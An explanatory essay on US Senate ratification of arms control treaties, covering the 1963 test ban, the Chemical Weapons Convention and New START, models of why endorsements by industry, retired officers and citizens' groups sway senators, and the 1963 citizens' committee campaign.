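# Industry, veterans and civic coalitions in arms control ratification campaigns

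## The Senate's two-thirds rule and the outside groups that campaign over treaties

A US president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present approve it, a step the Constitution calls advice and consent. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat a treaty that the president, the armed forces and most of the public support.

Presidents rarely have enough safe votes in their own party to reach the two-thirds of the Senate that a treaty needs, so they have looked for help outside government. The industry that a treaty would regulate, retired officers and former officials, and citizens' groups have all campaigned for arms control treaties, which limit weapons or open them to inspection. The main precedents are the 1963 nuclear test ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate approved in 1997, and the 2010 New START treaty. A treaty on artificial intelligence would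 also need a two-thirds vote.

A president can avoid the rule by making an executive agreement, which binds the country under international law but does not go to the Senate as a treaty. More than 90 percent of US international agreements since 1939 have taken this form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001). Arms control is the main exception in military affairs. When the Senate approved treaties on conventional forces in 1991 and on long-range nuclear weapons in 1992, it declared that it would consider any agreement that limited US forces in a militarily significant way only as a treaty.

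### From signature to ratification

Signing an arms control treaty does not commit the United States to its terms. The president sends the signed text to the Senate, sometimes months later, and it goes to the Foreign Relations Committee whatever its subject. The committee can recommend approval or rejection, or send the treaty on without a recommendation. It can also do nothing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) points out. Unlike a bill, which dies when a two-year Congress ends, a treaty stays with the committee until somebody acts on it. One protocol on the law of the sea stayed there for more than forty years.

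If the committee backs the treaty, it drafts a resolution of ratification, which is the text the Senate votes on. The resolution approves the treaty and may attach conditions, which bind the president without changing the treaty's text. A condition might require a yearly report or a formal assurance that inspectors can detect cheating. Senators may also propose changes to the treaty itself, but they seldom do because the other countries would have to agree to them.

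The treaty then waits at least a day on the Senate's calendar before the majority leader, who heads the larger party, brings it to the floor. Senators debate it, vote on conditions and then vote on the resolution. If the resolution passes, the president must still sign a document of ratification and exchange it with the other country, or deposit it if there are many parties, before the treaty can take effect. A president who dislikes the Senate's conditions can decline to do so.

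The final vote on a treaty requires a two-thirds majority, but adding or removing a condition requires only a simple majority. Opponents can therefore also block a treaty by attaching a condition that no president could meet in time. The resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention reached the floor in 1997 with 33 conditions, and treaty supporters regarded five as "killers". One would have barred US ratification until Russia had ratified. Krepon, Smithson and Parachini (1997), in *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, record that the Senate removed all five, the two closest by 56 votes to 44. The other 28 conditions remained in the resolution.

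### Where a treaty can stall

The Senate does not often vote a treaty down. The Congressional Research Service found that it far more often holds no vote on a treaty that lacks enough support. Outside supporters therefore have to help get a treaty onto the Senate's schedule before any endorsement can influence the floor vote.

The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee is the earliest obstacle. Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican who chaired the committee in the late 1990s, opposed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear test explosions. President Bill Clinton submitted the treaty in September 1997. By the following summer Helms had held no formal hearing on it, according to *Holding the CTBT Hostage in the Senate* (Kimball 1998), an article by a supporter of the treaty. The full Senate can take a treaty from the committee by passing a special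 resolution, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Executive Calendar* describes such resolutions as very rare.

A committee can still outvote its chairman. In 1996 Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, assembled a bipartisan group that replaced chairman Helms's draft resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention with a more favorable one and won the committee vote 13 to 5. Lugar had that chance only because Helms had already agreed, in a deal on another bill, to let the treaty out of committee.

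Once a treaty is out of committee, the timing of the Senate vote depends on the majority leader. In 1997, Majority Leader Trent Lott of Mississippi obtained concessions from President Clinton before he would schedule the vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The power of a single senator is harder to determine. The Senate normally arranges its business by unanimous consent, so one objection can upset a schedule. But the leader can move to take up a particular treaty, and senators cannot debate that motion, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Sixty senators can then limit debate on the treaty itself through cloture, as the Senate did in 1992 by 87 votes to 6 for START I, a treaty cutting US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. Krepon and colleagues argue that opponents of the chemical treaty used the practice of unanimous consent to raise the number of senators needed for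 a debate from 60 to 100, which overstates what the rules require.

A treaty with 67 firm supporters should also have the 60 votes needed for cloture. A lone objector can mainly delay the leader, since the Senate may spend up to 30 more hours on a treaty after cloture. A leader who is lukewarm about the treaty may decide that other business matters more. The leader's motion is also of no use while the treaty is still in committee.

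### Three treaties and their votes

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow in August 1963, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris leaves the testing country's territory. According to the JFK Library, exempting underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections, which the Soviet government feared would be a cover for spying.

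The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. It forbids countries to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any factories that produced such weapons. Because many of the ingredients also have commercial uses, private chemical companies must report on their activities and admit international inspectors.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them. Each country could inspect the other's bases. The treaty ran until February 2026.

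For all three, the yes votes on the Senate floor had to be at least twice the no votes. An opponent who stays away therefore helps a treaty, because the president needs two fewer yes votes for each missing no vote. The best-known treaty to fail under this rule is the Treaty of Versailles, which ended the First World War with Germany and set up the League of Nations. In March 1920 it won a majority of 49 to 35 but failed because it needed 56 votes.

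| | 1963 test ban | 1997 chemical weapons | 2010 New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 80–19 | 74–26 | 71–26 |
| Yes votes needed | 66 | 67 | 65 |
| Yes votes from the president's side | 55 | 45 | 58 |
| Republican votes needed | 11 | 22 | 7 |
| Republican votes won | 25 | 29 | 13 |
| Votes to spare | 14 | 7 | 6 |

All three presidents were Democrats. In 1997 Clinton had the support of all 45 Democratic senators and needed 22 of the 55 Republicans. Just before the debate the White House counted only eight Republicans as solidly in favor, so it needed another 14 from senators who were leaning or undecided. In the end 29 Republicans voted for the treaty, which would have failed if eight of its supporters had switched sides.

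Barack Obama had fewer senators to win over in 2010. All 58 members of the Democratic caucus, including two independents, voted for New START. Three Republicans missed the vote, which lowered the requirement from 67 votes to 65, so he needed seven Republicans and got 13. The treaty would have failed if seven of its supporters had voted no.

In 1963 Democrats held 67 Senate seats, and the 66 who voted on the test ban could have approved it on their own only if they all voted yes. But 11 of them voted no, most of them southerners, including Richard Russell of Georgia, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee. John F. Kennedy therefore needed Republican votes, and 25 of the 33 Republicans who voted supported him. In *Statement by the President Following the Senate Vote*, Kennedy (1963) thanked the leaders of both parties. His campaign had to reassure doubtful senators in both parties, whereas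 in 1997 and 2010 every doubtful vote that mattered was Republican.

Treaties that Republican presidents sent to the Senate have often won approval far more easily. Richard Nixon's treaty limiting missile defenses passed by 88 to 2 in 1972, and Ronald Reagan's treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles passed by 93 to 5 in 1988. Democratic senators usually support arms control, so a Republican president who brings along most of his own party has more votes than he needs. Outside help is probably most useful to a Democratic president with too few Democrats in the Senate. Republican origins do not guarantee Republican support, however. Negotiators working for Reagan and George H. W. Bush shaped the Chemical Weapons Convention, but 26 Republicans voted against it.

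### What outside supporters have to offer

The regulated industry consists of the companies that would have to report, admit inspectors or limit their business under a treaty. These companies know what compliance would cost, while few senators can judge whether an inspection would cripple a factory or expose its trade secrets. When the companies say they can accept the burden, opponents who claim to be protecting business have a harder case to make. In the 1990s the leading group speaking for regulated companies was the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the main trade body of large US chemical companies. Companies also have their own interests, and one may back a treaty because the rules suit it or because they will hurt a competitor more.

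Retired officers and former officials give a campaign credibility on national security. Many senators who vote no worry that a treaty will weaken the country, and a general who has commanded troops or a former secretary of defense can address that worry with an authority few senators have. Serving officers can testify too, but they work for the president who wants the treaty. Retired officers are free to oppose it, which makes their support more convincing. In 1997, however, three former secretaries of defense helped lead the coalition of groups and former officials that campaigned against the Chemical Weapons Convention.

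Citizens' groups influence senators through voters. They can organize letters and visits to a senator's office, commission polls, and bring in churches, scientists or veterans whom a senator would not want to offend. Under US tax law, however, a charity that spends a substantial part of its time and money on lobbying can lose its tax exemption. Krepon and colleagues report that this limit caused friction among the groups working for the chemical treaty. A favorable poll also has much less influence on senators than an organized constituency. In June 1998, surveys that Kimball describes found that about three-quarters of voters in six states with undecided senators wanted the Senate to approve the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Helms still held no hearing, and the Senate rejected the treaty the following year.

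Any of these groups may give a wavering senator political cover, which is a reason, often a trusted person's endorsement, to offer supporters who dislike the vote. The effect of that cover is difficult to measure because the president also made concessions in each of the three successful campaigns. Kennedy accepted four "safeguards" in 1963, including a vigorous program of underground testing. Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. Clinton accepted the 28 conditions and agreed to merge three foreign policy agencies into the State Department, as Helms had long wanted. He also telephoned undecided Republicans himself.

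The explanations people gave afterwards do not separate these influences. Bob Dole, the former Republican leader, said the conditions had led him to drop his opposition to the chemical treaty. Lott pointed to a letter in which Clinton promised to consider withdrawing if other countries abused the treaty. Both men had reason to stress what their party had won, since conservatives were accusing Republicans who voted for the treaty of selling out. The fullest account of the campaign is also biased, because two of its three authors, Amy Smithson and John Parachini, had spent months working for the treaty's approval.

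The Chemical Weapons Convention offers the nearest thing to a test of outside groups' influence, because it came close to a vote twice. In September 1996 it already had the support of the chemical industry and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior serving officers, but the White House withdrew it because it lacked the votes. Seven months later it passed with seven votes to spare. Industry support was evidently not enough by itself. By the second attempt, the presidential election was over, the treaty was five days from taking effect with or without the United States, Clinton was lobbying in earnest, and more retired commanders had spoken up. Any of these changes could have won the missing votes.

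## Why an endorsement can change a senator's vote

The companies and retired commanders who backed the Chemical Weapons Convention could have won votes in four ways. An endorsement may tell a senator something new about what a treaty would cost. It may take away an argument that opponents were using. It may give political cover to a senator who already wants to vote yes. Or it may make it riskier to vote no, because the endorser can cause trouble for the senator afterwards.

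An endorsement can change a senator's beliefs by providing new information, but its other effects can win a vote without changing anyone's mind about the treaty. Opponents find it harder to claim that inspections will ruin companies once the companies disagree, even if no senator believed the claim. An endorsement provides political cover only if it is public and the senator's supporters at home trust the endorser. A company can inform a senator in a private letter, but the senator cannot point to that letter when voters complain.

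How much a no vote hurts a senator politically depends on how the endorser can respond. A large employer in the senator's state, or a veterans' group with thousands of members there, can hurt the senator's chances at the next election. A retired general with no organization behind him usually cannot, however much senators respect his judgment. The same endorsement may have all four effects.

### How much a senator should learn

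Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way to measure the information in an endorsement. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a treaty's burdens on industry are bearable. The industry endorses 80 percent of bearable treaties and 10 percent of unbearable ones. (These numbers are illustrative, as are the others in this example.)

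Out of 100 treaties like this one, 40 would be bearable, and the industry would endorse 32 of them. It would also endorse 6 of the 60 unbearable ones. So 32 of its 38 endorsements would go to bearable treaties, and the senator who hears one should raise the estimate from 40 percent to 84 percent:

(0.40 × 0.80) / (0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.10) = 0.32 / 0.38 ≈ 0.84

An advocacy group that favors nearly every arms control treaty might endorse 95 percent of the bearable ones and 85 percent of the unbearable ones. By the same calculation, its endorsement would raise the senator's estimate only to 43 percent. An expected endorsement gives the senator little new information, even if the group is sincere and well informed.

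An industry can also lose credibility if it would profit from some treaties that are bad for the country. Suppose the senator again starts with a 40 percent estimate, this time that the treaty is good for the country. If the industry endorses 80 percent of good treaties and 60 percent of bad ones, its endorsement raises that estimate only to 47 percent. Critics who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, meaning that firms shape the rules to their own advantage, are in effect saying that those companies' endorsements are similarly weak evidence.

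| Endorser | Endorses good or bearable treaties | Endorses bad or unbearable treaties | Senator's estimate after an endorsement | Senator's estimate after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry that would bear the costs | 80% | 10% | 84% | 13% |
| Advocacy group | 95% | 85% | 43% | 18% |
| Industry that would profit either way | 80% | 60% | 47% | 25% |

The ratio between the two endorsement rates determines how far an endorsement raises the senator's estimate. The first industry is eight times as likely to endorse a bearable treaty as an unbearable one, while the advocacy group is almost equally likely to endorse either. But if the advocacy group declined to support a treaty, the senator's estimate would fall from 40 percent to 18 percent, a much bigger change than its support could produce. A president therefore gains little from the support of groups that usually favor arms control,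 but can lose a good deal if they withhold it.

The effect of an endorsement also depends on the senator's initial estimate. A senator who initially sees only a 5 percent chance that the treaty is bearable would raise that estimate to 30 percent after the first industry's endorsement, and would probably still vote no. This is one reason campaigns concentrate on undecided senators.

A senator learns more from several endorsements than from one only if the endorsers judge independently. A second endorser that is as reliable as the first industry and independent of it would raise the estimate from 84 percent to 98 percent. A second trade association that copies the first adds no information, although it may add political cover.

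Each endorser's knowledge is also limited. A chemical company can say what an inspection costs, but it has no special knowledge of whether a foreign government will cheat. Its endorsement should therefore have little effect on a senator whose doubts are about cheating.

### Why biased advisers can be useful

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, showed that, under certain reasonable circumstances, a rational decision maker relying on imperfect advice should seek out advisers who share their own leaning. The advantage comes from the occasions when such an adviser unexpectedly recommends against that leaning.

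Suppose a senator sees a 40 percent chance that a treaty's burdens are bearable and will vote for it only if that chance is above 60 percent. A neutral adviser who is right 65 percent of the time can raise the estimate to 55 percent at most, so the senator votes no whatever the adviser says. A skeptical adviser endorses only 40 percent of bearable treaties but just 5 percent of unbearable ones. An endorsement from this adviser raises the estimate to 84 percent, and the senator votes yes.

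Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's reasoning to foreign policy. She argued that a biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation can warn a leader of a policy's harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. Her case reverses the skeptical senator's, since a leader who likes a policy learns most when a known supporter of it objects.

Bias helps only up to a point. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, modeled a leader who can consult a well-informed but biased adviser, a less informed adviser who shares the leader's aims, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the other adviser to keep the informed one truthful, and eventually stops consulting the informed one. This is a serious problem for an endorser with a financial interest in the treaty, because senators can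 discount a bias they understand but cannot easily correct for an endorser who is willing to mislead them.

### Hawks, doves and bought endorsements

The saying that only Nixon could go to China rests on similar logic. Richard Nixon had spent years denouncing communism, so few Americans suspected him of being soft on Beijing when he visited in 1972. In *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) analyzed politicians who know more than voters but cannot simply tell them so, because voters are unsure of the politicians' ideology. They found conditions under which a party does better in elections the more out of character its policy is. A hawk, who usually favors military strength, is more convincing as a peacemaker than a dove, who usually favors cuts and negotiation.

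Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, applied the idea to arms control treaties. They built a mathematical model and compared it with the history of four US-Soviet and US-Russian agreements. In the model, politicians weigh consumption at home against military strength. If their country spends a share m of its resources on its military and the adversary spends a share f, a politician's satisfaction is

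(1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

where g is larger for more hawkish politicians. Suppose the country spends 20 percent and the adversary 10 percent. A dove with a g of 0.4 would like to cut spending to 10 percent even if the adversary cut nothing. A hawk with a g of 0.9 is content with 20 percent and would want to go down to about 16 percent only if the adversary halved its own spending. (These values are also illustrative.) The dove would sign a treaty that the adversary was going to break, and the hawk would not.

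Most senators know less than the president about whether the other side will comply with a treaty. They can learn little from a dovish president's signature, because a dovish president would have signed anyway. A hawkish colleague who has the same information as the president can settle the question by endorsing the treaty.

A hawkish senator can also demand a concession in return for endorsing a treaty. Kreps and colleagues argue that such an endorsement can still inform other senators, because a hawk who knows the adversary will cheat would demand a much larger concession than one who thinks the treaty is safe. Other senators can therefore judge the treaty by the size of the concession, provided they know what it was. Kreps and colleagues add that the concession should involve defense, because a favor on an unrelated matter would cast doubt on the endorser's assurances about national security.

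The clearest example is SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. Jimmy Carter's aides hoped that Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat known for his expertise on defense, would bring other senators with him. Lawton Chiles, a Florida Democrat, told a reporter that most senators had no time to master the subject, "so you look around for somebody you can trust." Nunn wanted the defense budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 percent after inflation. Carter had asked for 3 percent, and by mid-December he had offered about 4 percent. Nunn was still not fully satisfied when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter gave up on the vote.

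Republican presidents had to concede less to get similar agreements approved. The Senate approved George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia with no votes against it, and he made few concessions. New START had similar terms, but Obama had to promise the $85 billion for the nuclear weapons complex, and 26 senators still voted against it. Kreps and colleagues call the extra concessions that dovish presidents have to make a "ratification premium."

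The evidence covers only four treaties, and relations with Moscow differed from one to the next. Nunn also fits the theory imperfectly. The voting scores that Kreps and colleagues use to measure hawkishness place him slightly to the left of the senator whose vote would have been decisive, so his influence may have come more from his expertise. Kreps and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot easily distinguish a senator who fears the treaty from one who wants to deny the president a victory. Information about the treaty is irrelevant to the second kind of senator. Growing polarization raises the premium for Democratic presidents whichever motive is at work.

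The endorser in this model is a senator who has a vote and access to classified information. The reasoning applies fairly well to a former secretary of defense, but less well to companies. Kreps and colleagues note that few interest groups take part in most arms control debates, but many take part in debates over trade agreements. In trade debates, there are therefore more groups to satisfy, and the president is no longer Congress's main source of information. A treaty that sends inspectors into private factories is more like a trade agreement in both respects.

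### What survey experiments have found

Survey experiments offer cleaner evidence, because researchers can randomly assign who hears which message. Mattes and Weeks (2018) ran one in April and May 2017 with a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens. Participants read about a fictional president in 2027 who faced a tense rivalry with China in the Arctic. The researchers varied whether the president was known as a hawk or a dove, whether he was a Democrat or a Republican, and whether he withdrew troops and canceled military exercises or kept things as they were.

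The peace gesture raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35 percentage points compared with doing nothing, but raised disapproval of a hawkish president by only 12. Participants were more confident that the gesture served the national interest when it came from a hawk, and they were more likely to see that hawk as a moderate. They then learned how China had responded. If China took advantage, both presidents lost support, the dove more than the hawk. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained support while the dove still lost support.

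The result supports the idea that people are more persuasive when they take positions that go against their reputation, but the experiment tested this with a president rather than an outside endorser, and it did not test a treaty with inspections.

*Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (Golby, Feaver and Dropp, 2018) reports experiments with nearly 12,000 completed interviews, in which some participants were told that senior military leaders supported or opposed an intervention abroad. Opposition from the military lowered participants' support for the intervention more than its endorsement raised it. The officers' opinions worked mainly by changing how legitimate the mission seemed, and less by changing whether people expected it to succeed. If people react to treaties in the same way, a general's endorsement may do more to give senators political cover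 than to inform voters about the treaty.

Kreps and colleagues consider the backing of the Joint Chiefs of Staff necessary for a treaty but not always sufficient, which fits this imbalance. Presidents choose the chiefs and can pick people who agree with them. Like the advocacy group in the table, the chiefs are expected to support a treaty and could do it great damage by opposing it.

For *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (2025), Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, then ran an experiment in the United States and Britain on messages from experts and politicians. They argue that most people know little about arms control and judge treaties by simple rules of thumb, according to the Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on public support for arms control*. Opinion on a particular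 treaty is therefore easy to change, so endorsers on either side have a chance to influence it.

Who the endorser is may matter more on some issues than on others. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, compared a range of international issues and found that on some, people responded even to unnamed experts or experts from the other party, while on others only messages with a party label changed their views. A retired general with no party ties may therefore help a treaty most early on, before voters come to see it as one party's cause.

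### From the public to the Senate

These experiments are most relevant to political cover. If voters object less to a peace gesture when a hawk makes it, a senator who can name hawkish supporters of a treaty probably runs a smaller risk at home. Public opinion can also influence officials' own views. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with British parliamentarians and US and British officials. Those who learned that the public strongly supported using nuclear weapons first against a country without them became more willing to endorse such use themselves. The effect was weaker for retaliation after a nuclear attack.

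The experiments are much weaker evidence of what a senator learns from an endorsement. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, attributes differences between officials and the public partly to how little the public knows about the subject and partly to how little attention people pay to it. Senators can get classified briefings and question the negotiators. They may be harder to sway than a survey respondent who has just read about the issue, or they may give more weight to an endorser whose record they know. A survey of the public cannot show which is true, and it does not reproduce the pressures from party leaders and donors or the chance to trade a vote for a larger defense budget.

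Voters' inattention also weakens the threat behind an endorsement, because senators have little reason to fear voters who agree with a treaty but will not remember how their senators voted on it. In December 2010, just before the vote on New START, a Pew survey that Kreps and colleagues cite found majority support for the treaty, but 83 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?* reports a poll for two groups that favor arms control, which found 91 percent of Americans in favor of capping US and Russian arsenals. New START has nonetheless expired with no replacement.

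Participants in many experiments also hear from only one side, whereas senators hear from both. Scott Sagan of Stanford and Benjamin Valentino of Dartmouth have instead tested hawkish and dovish arguments about nuclear weapons against each other. This is closer to a ratification campaign, where the opposing coalition has its own endorsers. Stanford's security research center describes the approach in *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* and says it has since influenced work on public support for arms control.

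## Citizens' committees and public opinion in the 1963 test ban campaign

In the summer of 1963, the Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, a new group backed by President Kennedy, campaigned for the Senate to approve the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Edward Teller, a physicist who had played a central part in developing the hydrogen bomb, had toured the country and appeared on television to oppose any limit on nuclear testing. Some later accounts give the committee most of the credit for the treaty's approval, but the Senate votes may owe more to the treaty's terms and to Kennedy's bargain with the military.

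### A committee with the president behind it

According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, Kennedy formed the citizens' committee to promote the treaty's approval, and Norman Cousins masterminded it. Cousins edited the *Saturday Review*, a magazine of the arts and public affairs. According to *Peacemaker in the Cold War* (Pietrobon 2016), his nonpartisan editorials had earned him the respect of officials and the public, and three presidents used him as an unofficial adviser. He had also carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, during the test ban negotiations.

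Cousins had already organized 30 groups that favored arms control to lobby for a test ban, an effort that formally began in October 1962, according to Graham's *The Politics of Failure* (1989), a study of public opinion and four arms control efforts. The citizens' committee then reached beyond such groups. Its members included religious leaders, union representatives, scientists, Nobel Prize winners and some business executives, according to a Common Dreams article by the peace activist Ken Butigan (2013).

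Cousins planned the campaign with Kennedy, White House officials and congressional leaders, much of it out of public view. On August 7, two days after the treaty was signed, Kennedy recorded a meeting with committee members. According to the tape description in the Miller Center's *Meetings* (1963), he thanked them for helping to sway public opinion, and they told him what they had done so far and discussed an advertising campaign they were about to run. Much of the discussion is hard to hear over a nearby jackhammer until Kennedy asks for the drilling to stop.

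A senator who knew about these meetings would have learned little from the committee's endorsement. Its members could still give the senator political cover, because a business executive or a minister had standing with voters that did not depend on the White House.

Kennedy told members at the August 7 meeting that they were taking on a very tough job and had his total support, according to a book by James Douglass that Butigan quotes. He had sounded more optimistic at a news conference on August 1, where he said he was confident that the Senate would ratify the treaty after a thorough debate, according to a summary by Realtime1960s. Presidents have reason to sound calm to reporters and worried to volunteers, so neither remark reliably shows how many votes he had.

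### Why SANE did not front the campaign

Cousins was already co-chair of the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), a well-known organization that wanted a test ban and that he had helped found in 1957. SANE's first newspaper advertisement, which Cousins wrote and 48 prominent Americans signed, called on all countries to suspend testing immediately. Wittner credits SANE and similar groups with stirring up the public concern that helped bring about a pause in US, British and Soviet tests from 1958 to 1961.

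SANE had become known for warning about fallout, the radioactive debris that nuclear explosions in the air scatter over a wide area. Time's skeptical article *The Atom*, subtitled "How Sane the SANE?", quoted the group's claim that past tests would cause thousands of babies to be born with malformations. Fallout worried people, but it was a weak argument for a treaty. In a 1963 Harris poll, only 10 percent of the public gave reducing fallout as their reason for favoring a test ban agreement.

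Graham argues that the public, unlike campaigners, had long treated a unilateral halt to testing and an agreement that also bound the Soviet Union as separate issues. Most Americans opposed the first and supported the second. Gallup's polls fit this account. In April 1957, 64 percent said the United States should stop testing if all other nations, including Russia, did so. A year later, Gallup asked whether the United States should stop testing, without mentioning other countries, and only 28 percent said yes. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, between the two polls, which may explain some of the drop.

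Cousins had seen the weaker argument fail in 1956, after he helped persuade Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, to make ending nuclear tests a key issue. According to Graham, Stevenson either proposed that the United States stop testing by itself or neglected to say that the Soviets would have to stop too. President Eisenhower had confidential State Department polls showing how unpopular a unilateral halt was, and he attacked the proposal as one-sided. Stevenson got no warning from his mail because most of the people who wrote to him about testing agreed with him.

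According to Graham, the groups that Cousins organized began only in late spring 1963 to stress in their mass publicity that a ban would bind both sides. Graham probably overstates the contrast with their earlier message. SANE's first advertisement had asked every country to stop testing, and SANE later published a pamphlet titled *A Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Now*. But a voter who knew SANE mainly for its warnings about fallout may not have noticed that it wanted the Soviets to stop as well.

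A new committee avoided much of this history. Business executives and union officials could endorse the treaty without joining a peace organization, and opponents could not answer them by quoting SANE's old advertisements. A doubtful senator would also have learned very little from SANE's support, because everybody expected it. These are probably the main reasons Cousins and Kennedy gave the campaign a different name, although the same man was directing it.

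### Advertisements, debates and letters

The committee was about to begin advertising when its members met Kennedy on August 7, less than seven weeks before the vote. Cousins could respond more quickly on television to Teller, the treaty's best-known critic, and the two debated several times. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Norman Cousins, 1986* (1986), Cousins acknowledged that Teller's tour and television appearances had influenced the public.

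Cousins, a magazine editor, knew far less about nuclear weapons than Teller, but other scientists could debate Teller on technical grounds. The Federation of American Scientists, a national organization founded in 1946, endorsed the treaty on July 31. Its statement in the *Nuclear Test Ban Special* (1963) noted that some of its members had helped develop nuclear weapons, and responded to the two main technical objections to the treaty.

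Critics feared that the Soviet Union would cheat. The federation replied that a country had almost no chance of conducting a militarily important series of tests in the forbidden places undetected. Hiding a large explosion behind a shield in deep space might cost about $100 million and could still fail. A country that wanted smaller tests could do them far more easily underground, where the treaty allowed them.

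Critics also warned that the treaty would stop the United States from building a defense against missiles. According to the federation, the hardest problems in missile defense were telling a real warhead from a decoy and dealing with many incoming objects at once. Neither depended mainly on the design of the defender's warhead, which engineers could develop with underground tests. The federation conceded that some measurements, such as how a nuclear explosion blinds radar, might require tests in the atmosphere.

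The same newsletter shows how treaty supporters chose which senators to approach. It listed 20 as probable no votes and 24 as needing encouragement, the latter including Everett Dirksen of Illinois, the Republican leader. The federation had put every senator it had the slightest doubt about in the second group. That left 56 safe votes, 11 short of the 67 needed if the full Senate voted.

The federation told its members to visit their senators and to persuade other people to write, especially businessmen, who should use company letterhead. It particularly wanted letters from people who had never written to a senator before. It also told members to ask local ministers to discuss the test ban on Sunday and urge their congregations to write. A long-distance telephone call was useful too, if a letter or visit followed.

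These instructions make sense if senators discount mail from the usual activists. A letter from a local company shows that support has spread to people a senator may need at the next election, and one from a first-time writer suggests that the issue matters enough to change the writer's vote.

The newsletter also explained how to get free time on the radio. On July 26 the Federal Communications Commission had reaffirmed that a station airing one view on a public issue must give spokesmen for other views a similar opportunity. The commission was thinking mainly of racial segregation, but the federation saw that the rule would help treaty supporters reply to hostile programs. Other supporters lobbied the Senate in person. In the Council for a Livable World's *Building on Our Gains for CTBT and Remembering* (2009), a former lobbyist recalled working for the treaty with Cousins and Hubert Humphrey,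 a Democratic senator from Minnesota.

### What the polls and the mail showed

A week before the final talks opened in Moscow, *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) reported that 47 percent of the public favored an agreement without conditions. Another 26 percent favored one with conditions: 11 percent wanted the Soviets to keep their word, 11 percent insisted on inspections and the rest wanted American terms. Nearly all of the 17 percent who opposed an agreement expected the Soviets to break it.

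Louis Harris also worked as Kennedy's pollster, and the Democratic National Committee reprinted the article. But Gallup found majority support as well. In its August poll, 61 percent said the Senate should approve the treaty, 18 percent said it should not, and 21 percent had no opinion. The question and results appear in *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, a release from the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which was campaigning for a later treaty.

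Support may not have fallen between July and August. Harris had asked about an agreement that did not yet exist, while Gallup asked about a specific text and a Senate vote. The treaty had no on-site inspections, so some of the 11 percent who had demanded them may have stopped supporting it. Without that 11 percent, support in the Harris poll would have been 62 percent, almost the same as Gallup's figure, though the match may be a coincidence. Opposition hardly differed between the two polls.

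Many people had not formed an opinion on the test ban treaty. A survey by the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center found that 47 percent of women and 22 percent of men either had no opinion or had never heard of it. About 13 percent of each group opposed it.

Cousins recalled that letters to Congress, by contrast, had once run 15 to 1 against a test ban and later became almost even.

| Measure of opinion | For | Against | Undecided |
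|---|---|---|---|
| Harris poll, July 1963 | 73% | 17% | 10% |
| Gallup poll, August 1963 | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Mail to Congress at its most hostile, as Cousins recalled it | about 6% | about 94% | – |
| Mail to Congress after the shift, as Cousins recalled it | about half | about half | – |

If opinion was roughly as Harris found it, an opponent of the treaty was more than 60 times as likely as a supporter to write when the mail ran 15 to 1 against (15 × 73 / 17 ≈ 64), and still about four times as likely when the mail was balanced. The treaty's supporters therefore needed to change people's minds less than they needed to get those who already agreed with them to tell their senators.

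The committee was probably not responsible for most of this shift. Cousins attributed it to Kennedy's appeal to the American people and said it happened before the president felt justified in proposing a treaty. The committee's advertising came later. The groups Cousins had been organizing since 1962 may have contributed, but he gave no dates for the two counts and was speaking 23 years after the event.

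The Harris poll of July 1963 and the Gallup poll of that August both found that fewer than one in five Americans opposed the treaty. Some later accounts present the campaign as a much more dramatic reversal of public opinion. Butigan writes that polls in August showed 80 percent of the public opposed, and that the committee turned this into 80 percent support in little more than a month. He names no pollster, and the Harris and Gallup results contradict him.

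The claim that most Americans opposed the treaty is wrong, and the 80 percent figure does not fit the letters to Congress either. Mail that runs 15 to 1 against a treaty is about 94 percent hostile, and by Cousins's account the mail had become nearly even before August. Somebody may have confused hostile letters with a poll, or reported a late figure for public support as opposition, but there is no proof of either.

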